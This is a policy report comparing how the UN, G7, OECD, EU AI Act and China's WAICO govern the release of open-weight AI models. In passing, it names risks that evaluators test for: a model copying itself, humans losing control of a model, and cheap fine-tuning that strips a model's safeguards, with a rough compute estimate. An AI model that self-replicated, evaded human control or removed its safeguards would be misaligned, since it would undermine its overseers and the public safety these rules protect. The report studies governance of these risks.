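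The United Nations (2026) announced that the panel's first comprehensive report is also due in 2027. The panel plans shorter thematic briefs on urgent issues as well. The subjects it has named include the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, but not open models. The list is not final, and the panel has said it is ready to take on tasks that member states set. Governments could ask it to compare tests for open-weight models or to estimate what different release conditions would cost poorer countries.

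The General Assembly expects to review the Global Digital Compact at its session beginning in September 2027. Under the Compact's definition, an open AI model must already "do no harm" to count as a public good. In the review, governments could also say which checks a developer should make before claiming that status.

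## The G7 and the OECD

The G7 consists of seven wealthy democracies and the European Union. A few days before the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, it published a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD runs a public reporting system for that code and has also written a paper on open model weights.

### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven voluntary actions. G7 leaders began work on the code at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. The G7 intended the actions as guidance while governments worked on more lasting rules, and each country may apply them in its own way.

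The code is more specific about testing than any summit declaration. Under the code, developers should test a system at several points in its life, especially before deployment, in secure environments and partly with independent outsiders. Among other things, they should test whether the system makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to build, can find and exploit software flaws, and can copy itself or train other models. For every significant new release, they should publish the system's capabilities, limitations and safety test results.

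The code does not mention open-source or open-weight models. Its actions apply to any advanced system, but some depend on the developer still controlling it. The last column of this table shows what a developer can still do once anyone can download the weights, a distinction the G7 did not draw.

| Action | What the code asks | If the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk assessment | Test the system and reduce its risks throughout its life | Can test before release, but cannot maintain safeguards in downloaded copies |
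| 2. Misuse after deployment | Look for flaws, incidents and misuse, and act on them | Can collect reports and offer fixes, but cannot monitor users |
| 3. Public reporting | Publish abilities, limitations and test results | Can comply fully |
| 4. Information sharing | Share evaluations and incident reports | Can share evaluations, but needs others to report incidents |
| 5. Governance | Adopt and publish risk management policies | Can comply fully |
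| 6. Security | Protect weights, servers and data from theft and insiders | Can protect the weights only until release |
| 7. Labelling | Mark AI-generated content where feasible | Can build in a mark, but users may remove it |
| 8. Research | Invest in safety research | Can comply fully |
| 9. Global challenges | Give priority to problems such as climate and health | Can comply fully |
| 10. Standards | Help develop and use technical standards | Can comply fully |
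| 11. Data | Manage training data and protect privacy and copyright | Can comply for its own training, but users can add other data later |

Action 2 depends most on the developer keeping control of the model. A developer that releases the weights can still reward outsiders for reporting flaws, as the code suggests, and outsiders who have the weights may find more flaws.

With an open model, a company has to do almost everything in Action 1 before release. As with the Seoul commitments, it can comply by examining only the intact model, because the G7 did not ask for a test after fine-tuning. The code specifies checks, as the third step of the five-step scale requires, but does not adapt them to open weights.

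Action 6 leaves unclear whether the code permits open release. Under it, developers should keep the weights of advanced systems in a secure environment with limited access, which a strict reader could take as a ban on publishing them. But the G7 gives the purpose as preventing unauthorised access and "unsanctioned release", which implies that a release can also be sanctioned. The code does not specify who can sanction one, and the natural reading is that the developer decides. A later passage on insider threats covers only "proprietary and unreleased" weights, a phrase that companies also accepted in Seoul seven months later.

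The introduction comes closest to limiting release, stating that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that facilitate terrorism, promote criminal misuse or pose substantial risks to safety and security. A government could cite this passage to oppose the publication of a dangerous model, but the G7 set no threshold for a "substantial" risk and did not assign anyone to judge it.

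### Who reports to the OECD

In March 2024, G7 ministers promised to find ways to monitor how organisations apply the code, with the OECD's help. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it at the Paris summit in February 2025, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study of the first round of reporting under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). The first version had 39 questions, and the OECD publishes every answer in full. By January 2026, 57 countries had joined a "Friends Group" that supports the Hiroshima process, so its audience is much larger than the G7.

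At the end of November 2026, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a running list of the reports, contained 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft appear in both years, and the OECD (2025) named Google among the first to report. Many of the other reporting organisations, including the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea, use AI or build products with it but do not train frontier models. French organisations submitted ten of the 35 reports from 2026, the year France held the G7 presidency.

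Several of the most important publishers of open weights are missing from the list. Neither Meta nor any Chinese developer has reported. When the OECD (2026) launched a second version of the questionnaire in May, more than 50 organisations, including Mistral, had pledged to complete a report, but Mistral was still absent six months later. The OECD accepts reports at any time but asked for them by 1 September for inclusion in its next review.

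Chinese companies, which now publish the most capable open-weight models, appear to be ineligible to report under the G7's system. An organisation can report only if it is based in a member country of the OECD or of the Global Partnership on AI (a related body), or in a country that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. The Seoul commitments had no such condition, and the Chinese company Z.AI signed them.

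The reports are also weak evidence of good conduct. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that an organisation is eligible, has answered all the questions and has supplied working links, but they do not verify its claims. The strongest sanction is removal from the list, which can follow if the organisation's answers prove false or it acts against them. A company that exaggerates its testing therefore risks some damage to its reputation, but only if someone outside the OECD notices.

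The reports are also hard to compare. Of the 24 that Bogen and colleagues examined, 13 described practices across the whole organisation, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and only one concentrated on specific models. The reports ranged from nine to 60 pages. Bogen and colleagues see this flexibility as a strength because it lets very different organisations take part. For open weights it is a serious drawback, since a developer publishes one model at a time, and an account of its general practices does not show whether that model was safe to release.

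### What open-weight developers tell the OECD

The Israeli company AI21 treats open release mainly as a contribution to science. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), AI21 says in at least six answers that it published a new model as open source to advance research on model design. Two of those answers respond to questions about incidents, although releasing a model openly does not report any incidents.

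AI21 gives more detail on testing. It hires outside firms and writes thousands of hostile prompts for each of 60 rules of behaviour. The three benchmarks it names measure toxic language and truthfulness. It does not describe testing whether its models would help with weapons or cyberattacks, testing a fine-tuned copy, or deciding separately whether to publish the weights. AI21's models were not at the frontier, so such tests may have mattered less for them, but the company did not make that argument.

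A report can quickly go out of date. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published in April, described unreleased weights as core intellectual property that only staff who needed them could use. OpenAI's protections against misuse included automated filters, human reviewers and action against abusive users on its own platform. Four months later, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, which users can run without any of these protections.

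OpenAI announced the results of its fine-tuning tests on gpt-oss outside the G7's reporting system. Its next report to the OECD came out in October 2026, 14 months after gpt-oss was released. The rules call for a report at least once a year, though the OECD was replacing the questionnaire during that time. Even an annual report published on time would often come out after a model's weights were already public.

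The second version of the questionnaire, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, comes closer to addressing the release of open weights. It asks how an organisation defines the point at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable, and refers to the thresholds that companies promised in Seoul. It also asks who decides on deployment, what evidence they need and which safeguards must be in place first, with phased release as an example. A developer could use its answer to that question to explain why it published a model's weights and what would have stopped it from doing so.

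It could also leave the subject out. The sections on risk and security cover how developers store weights safely and monitor systems after deployment, but not whether they publish weights or test for hostile fine-tuning. Adding questions on those two points would be a small change to the form and would produce comparable answers from companies that now explain their open releases in different places, or not at all.

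### The OECD's paper on openness

In August 2025, soon after OpenAI published gpt-oss, the OECD released *AI Openness: A Primer for Policymakers*. It came from the Global Partnership on AI, which now works within the OECD. The paper's spectrum of openness draws on the Model Openness Framework of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software.

Openness also depends on the licence. Two companies can post the same kinds of files, but one may allow any use while the other forbids commercial services or military work. The OECD argues that licensing affects how widely people can use a model, how fast others can build on it, and what good or harm they can do with it.

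The OECD's data, which it calls experimental in its abstract, show a steady increase in the supply of foundation models. The OECD found that most commercial models are open-weight, but this is only weak evidence about risk, because the tally counts a small translation tool the same as a model near the frontier. It also doesn't measure how much people use each model.

The OECD lists benefits and risks but calls both lists "illustrative" and does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks. It also discusses marginal benefits alongside marginal risks, whereas the debate often focuses on the risks alone. A developer may argue that its release adds little risk because people can already download similar models, but by the same reasoning the release also adds less benefit. If the comparison is instead with a closed model, an equally good open one gives a hospital little new capability, but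 it has the new benefit of letting the hospital keep patients' data on its own machines.

The paper advises against deciding a release on marginal risk alone, but otherwise gives governments little direction. It does not propose a capability threshold, recommend a specific pre-release test or identify which models developers should keep closed. It therefore belongs on the second step of the scale (shared benefits and risks), although, as an analysis, it does not bind member governments. A ministry can use the paper to write clearer rules, whether to encourage open models or restrict them.

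Another OECD paper focuses on the benefits of openness. It connects openness with technological sovereignty and leaves the risks to future research, according to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*. A government that cites this paper for the economic value of openness still needs the primer, or a similar source, to decide which models are safe to publish.

### Evian, June 2026

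Sovereignty became urgent for several G7 members just before their summit in Evian, France, on 15 to 17 June 2026. The week before the summit, President Trump had ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models, citing national security. One of these models, Mythos, is very good at finding flaws in software. Organisations in more than 15 countries, including health, power and water companies, had been using it to check their own systems, according to NewsX's *Why Anthropic's Mythos Became The Hottest Topic At G7*.

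The official outcome was modest. According to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the leaders issued a joint statement promising closer coordination on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. They also assigned finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. The report mentions no commitment on open weights.

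The evidence for the summit's better-known result, a scheme for "trusted partners", is much weaker. Three unnamed diplomats told Reuters that leaders had discussed giving a limited number of partners access to the American models despite the ban. The Straits Times carried their account in *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*. One diplomat said that delegates had raised the idea mainly with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, around the opening dinner. Another said the partners could be countries or companies, and the third expected no statement about it. The diplomats did not say who would qualify, what the partners would have to promise or who could end their access.

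French President Emmanuel Macron confirmed on the record that access was under discussion. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reported that he expected progress within weeks and argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe's use of the best models was in the interest of both the United States and the EU. Neither remark amounts to an agreement, and neither leader asked for the weights of Mythos.

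### Selective access and open release

Trusted-partner access and open weights can both help a country that has no frontier company, but they meet different needs. A power grid operator that wants to find flaws in its software before attackers do needs one of the strongest models while few others have it. With trusted-partner access, the provider can check who the operator is, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Publishing the model's weights would give attackers the model at the same time as the operator.

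A ministry that plans to run public services on AI for ten years needs a model that no foreign government can switch off. The organisations that lost access to Mythos in June had presumably considered themselves trusted. Trusted-partner status does not meet the ministry's need, because access would last only as long as the US government approved.

Gomez (2026), in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, described the leaders' options as "sovereign AI or digital serfdom". Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, a Canadian company that competes with the large American developers, so he gains if governments see the choice this way. He also leaves out the option of combining the two, for example by using a restricted American model for cyber defence and an open-weight model for routine work.

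Countries outside the scheme would have more reason to object. The time it takes open models to catch up with closed ones helps defenders only if they can use the closed models. A country without access would spend that time defending its hospitals with weaker tools. When an open-weight model caught up, the country would get the capability at the same time as its attackers. Its government could reasonably see the scheme as a safety measure that a few allies keep for themselves, and invest in open weights in response. Supporters of a short list can reply that each additional partner creates another opportunity for someone to misuse or steal access to the model.

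About ten weeks after the Evian summit, Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3. By Z.AI's own figures, the model matched Mythos 5 at finding software flaws, but not at exploiting them. Governments that had no part in the trusted-partner talks could download it without anyone's permission.

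## The European Union's binding rules

The European Union can fine AI developers, whereas the summits, the United Nations, the G7 and the OECD can only make requests of them. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market as part of a commercial activity, wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges for the model. Uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market, so a developer in Beijing or California that posts its weights on Hugging Face has duties under the Act. Hugging Face does not take on those duties by hosting the file.

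The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets them. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, but they do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

### What an open licence waives

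The Act exempts developers from some paperwork if they release a model under a free and open-source licence. This exemption is in the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of the main rule on general-purpose models, and a neighbouring article waives the requirement to appoint a representative. Neither exemption applies to models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models.

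| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | Waived | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | Waived | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | Waived | Yes |
| Have a policy for respecting EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
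| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

EU lawmakers granted the waiver because they saw less need for separate documents when anyone can inspect a model's published weights and read a description of its architecture. The two remaining duties concern training data, which published weights do not reveal. An open licence does not make a dangerous model safer, so the developer of an open model with systemic risk has the same duties as the developer of a closed one.

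### Which licences qualify

The developer gets the waiver only if the licence lets anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model without payment. The developer must also publish the weights, information about the architecture, and enough about the model's use, abilities and limitations for others to build on it. Beyond that, it does not have to publish the training data or code. A model can therefore qualify as open source under the Act even if it is only open-weight by stricter definitions.

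Many downloadable models could still fail the test, because the Commission rejects several kinds of restriction:

- limits to research or non-commercial use
- bans on passing on the model or its components
- extra licences for companies whose user numbers exceed a set limit
- separate commercial licences for particular uses

Developers may require users to credit them and to share altered versions on the same terms. They may verify users' identity for safety reasons, as long as they do not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. They may also impose narrow bans on dangerous uses if the bans are proportionate and based on objective criteria.

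It is unclear whether the licence for Z.AI's GLM-5.3 qualifies the model for the waiver. Its revenue-based security review for hosting companies resembles the user limits that the Commission rejects, but Z.AI could defend the review as a safety condition. The question only matters if GLM-5.3 poses no systemic risk, because models that do cannot get the waiver under any licence.

A developer also loses the waiver if it makes money from access to the model. The Commission says this includes charging businesses while letting academics use the model free, requiring users to buy support, and offering the model only on a website that carries paid advertising. Collecting personal data in exchange for access also counts, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security. The developer can still sell optional services, including premium versions with more features. According to the Act's preamble,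 as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, posting a model in an open repository does not in itself count as making money from it.

### The compute threshold

The Act defines systemic risk in terms of "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission uses a lower threshold, 10²³, to decide whether a model that generates language, or turns text into images or video, is likely to be general-purpose.

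Developers can estimate the total before training begins. For a common type of language model, the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are pieces of text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights, which gives the formula's factor of six. The Commission uses the total number of parameters because it states the formula for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Some large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Counting only those active parameters is consistent with the Commission's general method of counting the operations the computers perform.

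| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 30 billion | 50 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 40 trillion |
| Calculation | 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) | 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³) |
| Training compute | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Presumed systemic risk | No | Yes |

The first model uses about a quarter of the threshold. The second exceeds it by only 20%. Because the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, the true figure could be above or below the threshold. The developer would still have to notify the Commission.

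A developer can also estimate its training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Based on the Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip, 10,000 of these chips running at half their top speed would cross the threshold in about 23 days.

The count includes fine-tuning and the computing power used to generate private training data, even data the developer later discards. It excludes the computing power used to train the "parent" model in distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. A distilled open-weight model could therefore be very capable and still fall below the threshold. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

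The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. An open-weight developer might make this argument, since open models usually trail closed ones by several months. But it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The developer also cannot use its safeguards to escape the classification, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk.

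The people who drafted the safety rules described below assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act.

### What developers promise to do before release

The Act states the systemic-risk duties in general terms. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, turns them into specific steps, and companies that follow it can more easily show that they comply with the law. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security.

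Before placing a model on the market, a signatory carries out a full risk assessment. The assessment always covers four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and humans losing control of the model. For each risk, the signatory defines measurable tiers based mainly on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It then decides, with a safety margin, whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and goes ahead only if it is.

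Companies still choose their own limits, as they did under the Seoul commitments, but they must now justify those limits to the AI Office, which can ask for the evidence. A company that set very high limits would have to explain why the resulting risk was acceptable.

The tests also suit open weights better than those in the G7's code of conduct. Evaluators must match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model and check whether its safeguards withstand "fine-tuning attacks". The signatory must choose safeguards that suit its planned release method. A model that passes as an online service could therefore fail as an open release.

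Samwald and colleagues suggest staged release as one safeguard, including keeping the weights private at first. They consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks, roughly half that time, though it may have done some of its testing before the announcement. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, unless they search for qualified ones and find none, or the model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one.

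That last exception is a form of marginal-risk assessment. A signatory can compare its model with a reference model that has already passed a full assessment or that reached the market before the Code of Practice was published. If the new model scores no higher on relevant tests and creates no materially different danger, the signatory can skip the outside evaluation. This is stricter than a comparison with a rival's latest release, because the signatory needs detailed knowledge of the reference model and must have no reason to think it unsafe. But the signatory may disregard minor increases in capability, so the gradual build-up of risk that the OECD warned about could still occur.

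### What changes on publication

Signatories promise to protect a model's weights from theft until they publish or securely delete them. This commitment treats publication as a legitimate choice, a point the G7 left unclear. The protection should at least take account of about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million.

Under a second exception, a signatory does not have to meet these security requirements for a model that is less capable than at least one model that anyone can already download. Guarding a weaker model closely makes little sense when a thief could download a better one. As open-weight models improve, this exception reduces the number of closed models that companies must protect under the Code of Practice.

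Monitoring continues after release but works differently for an open model. Özcan and colleagues observe that the Code of Practice puts more weight on safeguards before release and on warning downstream users, because developers struggle to follow what happens afterwards. Several of the suggested monitoring methods do not depend on the developer's own servers, such as rewarding people who report flaws, searching known malware and public forums for signs of misuse, or recording licence breaches.

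Outside researchers benefit more from publication. Signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model, and publishing the weights is one accepted way to do so. They must also offer access to the version with the fewest safeguards, but they can do this without publishing it.

After learning that its model was involved in a serious incident, a signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. A company may never learn of its model's role if the attacker used a downloaded copy, so signatories also promise to look through police reports, news and social media, and to make it easy for others to report incidents to them.

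### Who has signed

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 signatories in September 2026. They include Mistral, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, which have all published model weights. Anthropic and Microsoft have also signed, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI are not on the list. The developers of the most capable open-weight models have thus stayed out, although Meta and Z.AI signed the Seoul commitments. Mistral had no published thresholds for severe risk in mid-2025 but has now promised to define them.

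Companies that do not sign the Code of Practice have the same legal duties as those that do. They must show the AI Office how they comply by other means, for example by comparing their own measures with those in the Code, and they can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission may reduce a fine for a signatory that has kept its commitments under the Code.

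### Who answers for a modified model

Thousands of people may alter an open-weight model after its release, and the Commission does not want to regulate them all. It therefore treats someone who modifies a model as the new provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, a modification meets this test if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For the second model in the table above, the cutoff would be 4 × 10²⁴ operations. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk.

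Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation. Fine-tuning the same 50-billion-parameter model once on 100 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes 3 × 10¹⁶ operations by the usual estimate, less than a hundred-millionth of the amount that would make someone a provider. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could judge an unusual case differently, but it expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present.

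The original developer therefore keeps most of the responsibility. The Commission shifts it after a very large modification on the grounds that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen the new risks. Cheap fine-tuning is easy to foresee, and the developer should include it in the assessment before release. Anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model enough to shift responsibility takes on all the duties for the altered version, including notifying the Commission.

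A different rule applies when the original developer trains a model further. The Commission regards everything a developer builds from one large training run as the same model. A signatory that trained a systemic-risk model further, as Z.AI did to make GLM-5.3, would have to repeat the full assessment before releasing the new version.

### Enforcement and downloaded copies

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand information, test models itself, order a provider to reduce risks, and have a model recalled from the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that build products on a model can file complaints against its provider.

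With these powers, the EU reaches the fifth and last step of the scale, a legal duty with official checks, for models that pose systemic risk. No other forum covered so far has reached it. The EU is weaker on the fourth step, because its law sets no common level of dangerous ability at which a developer must keep its weights private.

Developers of models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. They do not have to retrain those models where that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out in the summer of 2026, so the extra time does not cover them.

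If the Commission ordered a developer to recall an open-weight model, the developer could delete its download page and ask hosting sites to remove the model, but could not retrieve existing copies. Hospitals and banks would still have good reason to stop using the model, and a fine could make the developer more careful with its next one. The fine would be harder to collect from a company with no offices or income in Europe, although such a company must appoint a representative in the EU if its model poses systemic risk.

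A foreign developer can also try to avoid the Act by clearly excluding the EU from its licence. If a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The company would then be responsible for documenting a training process it had never seen, which gives it a strong reason to choose another model. The exclusion would not stop a private person in Europe from downloading the file.

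The Commission's best chance to act is before a model is published. A developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can be before training starts, and the AI Office encourages informal contact during training. But the Code of Practice does not require signatories to wait for approval before release. They normally send their full safety report by the day of release, though a company acting in good faith can send a shorter version first and the rest up to 15 business days later. The AI Office could therefore receive the detailed test results of an open-weight model after the public has downloaded it.

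## China's forums and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China is not a member of the G7 or the OECD, and its government has promoted its own approach to AI governance at the yearly World AI Conference in Shanghai. In July 2026 it launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) there, an intergovernmental body whose tasks include supporting open-source AI.

### From proposal to treaty

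Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation when he opened the 2025 conference on 26 July. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) presented it as part of an effort to make AI development "open, inclusive and equitable". China also published a Global AI Governance Action Plan that year. One of its aims was to help developing countries in "truly accessing and utilizing AI", according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Both open weights and cheap services that run closed models can serve that aim.

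Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres attending. They agreed to put the headquarters in Shanghai and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more countries signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members but did not name the 38th, so the table omits it.

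| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
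| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

The first column of names comes from *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, an article on the entertainment site Supercar Blondie. The names fit Reuters' regional totals, which appear in The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

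The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it. China's legislature approved it on 6 November (Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026), and a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first country to ratify (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). Russia accepted the agreement later that month. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) says both Russia's decree and the agreement itself took effect on 26 November. The article names no third country, so the date may apply only to Russia.

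### What the members agreed

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, examined the agreement article by article. The members set themselves four purposes in Article 2:

- to develop human-centred AI that is available to all
- to widen cooperation in an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment
- to narrow the gap between countries by making AI technologies and services more accessible
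- to address AI's risks together while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI

Under Article 3, which limits WAICO to civilian AI, members will cooperate on science and technology and "encourage joint efforts to develop an open-source ecosystem". They will also match supply with demand, train people, coordinate their governance rules and technical standards, and work with the UN. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a group of mainly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists support for an open-source ecosystem as one of WAICO's three main functions.

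An open-source ecosystem can include software tools, shared data and hosting sites as well as model weights, so a member could keep its promise without helping anyone publish a model. Safety is a purpose of the whole organisation, but the members did not make it a condition of their open-source work. They did not agree on any test before release or any level of danger at which a developer should keep a model private. The agreement reaches only the first step of the five-step scale.

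WAICO could add a check later, because its tasks include coordinating rules and standards. Its Council, in which every member has a seat, could recommend a common test for models before developers publish their weights. China would have helped write this text, unlike the G7's code. Magliveras suggests that WAICO might even produce legally binding principles without a new treaty, but he does not identify an article that would let the Council bind companies.

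The Council decides by consensus if it can. Otherwise, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and two-thirds of all members must attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes would carry a decision if all 26 voted. If there were only three members and two voted, both would have to agree, not just one, as Magliveras warns. Magliveras mentions no veto, so China could be outvoted on a rule for open models, though it started and hosts the organisation.

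WAICO's funding rules could create a conflict of interest. Members pay annual dues on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, but WAICO may also accept money from companies and individuals. The Council must approve these gifts, and they must not distort the organisation's purposes. A developer of open-weight models could still help finance a body that promotes open-source AI and may one day set safety standards for it.

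### Xi Jinping on openness and control

President Xi Jinping opened the 2026 conference on 17 July with his first keynote speech in its nine-year history. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), the analyst Kristy Loke identifies four main points in the speech: openness and shared benefit, awareness and control of risks, respect for different cultures, and global governance by consensus. Loke considers openness central to all four.

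Xi also restated China's commitment to open-source AI. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China found this notable in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from a Stanford University project. Observers had speculated that Chinese companies would soon stop publishing their best models because training costs and the risks of release were growing. She took the speech as a sign that China was not ready to give up open source despite the safety concerns.

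In the same speech, Xi warned that people could lose control of AI. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, knows of no earlier time when he raised that risk specifically about AI. Xi called for an early warning system, new laws, technical monitoring and emergency plans. None of the analysts reports that he linked these measures to publishing model weights. An early warning system would be most useful for open models if it included tests before release.

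Analysts disagree about how seriously to take Xi's words on safety. Paul Triolo calls them groundbreaking, and a leading safety researcher joked to him that they "could have been written by me". Alvin Wang Graylin, writing in the same collection, reports that Chinese regulators mostly use "safety" to mean control of information, and that most Chinese labs treat safety as following government rules. The two accounts are compatible, since Triolo mainly describes a growing community of research institutes, while Graylin describes regulators and companies.

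In Shanghai, Guterres also called open source an important route to wider access to AI and praised China's experience with it, according to Caixin's *世界人工智能合作组织在上海成立 29个创始成员国签署协定* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Two weeks earlier, the UN's own scientific panel had warned of a safety gap between open and closed models.

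### Kimi K3 and the timing of its launch

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, just before the conference opened. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Compression can shrink the weights, but few small organisations could run the full model on their own machines.

In mid-August, Kimi K3 ranked third on the Vals Index, a comparison of AI models, behind two of Anthropic's Claude models, according to Chatham House. It did worse in the British and American cyber tests, but a model can be among the best at ordinary professional work and still lag at breaking into networks. A government choosing a model for its offices would care more about the Vals ranking than about the cyber tests, which a government worried about the release of the weights would look at first.

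Chatham House argues that China's attempt to shape global rules would gain little support without models of this quality. The delegates in Shanghai had a recent example in Kimi K3, a strong model that they could adapt and use at a much lower price than the leading American ones. Chinese models also had an existing base of users, since people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models nearly a billion times.

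DigiChina describes the timing of the launch as "seemingly coordinated" with the conference but offers no evidence that the government arranged it. Samm Sacks, who visited Moonshot's stand, found it plain compared with others in the hall. An employee told her the model was "the next DeepSeek moment", a reference to the Chinese company whose cheap open model had surprised the American industry. The launch alarmed policymakers in Washington.

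Moonshot had promised to publish the weights within ten days of Xi's speech. The promise was therefore part of the conference before outsiders had done much to check the model's safety.

### What developing countries could gain

The usual advantages of open weights are low cost, local adaptation and access that no supplier can withdraw. They matter most to countries with small budgets and no frontier company. The value of secure access became much clearer on 12 June, five weeks before the signing, when US export controls cut off many foreign users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* recounts.

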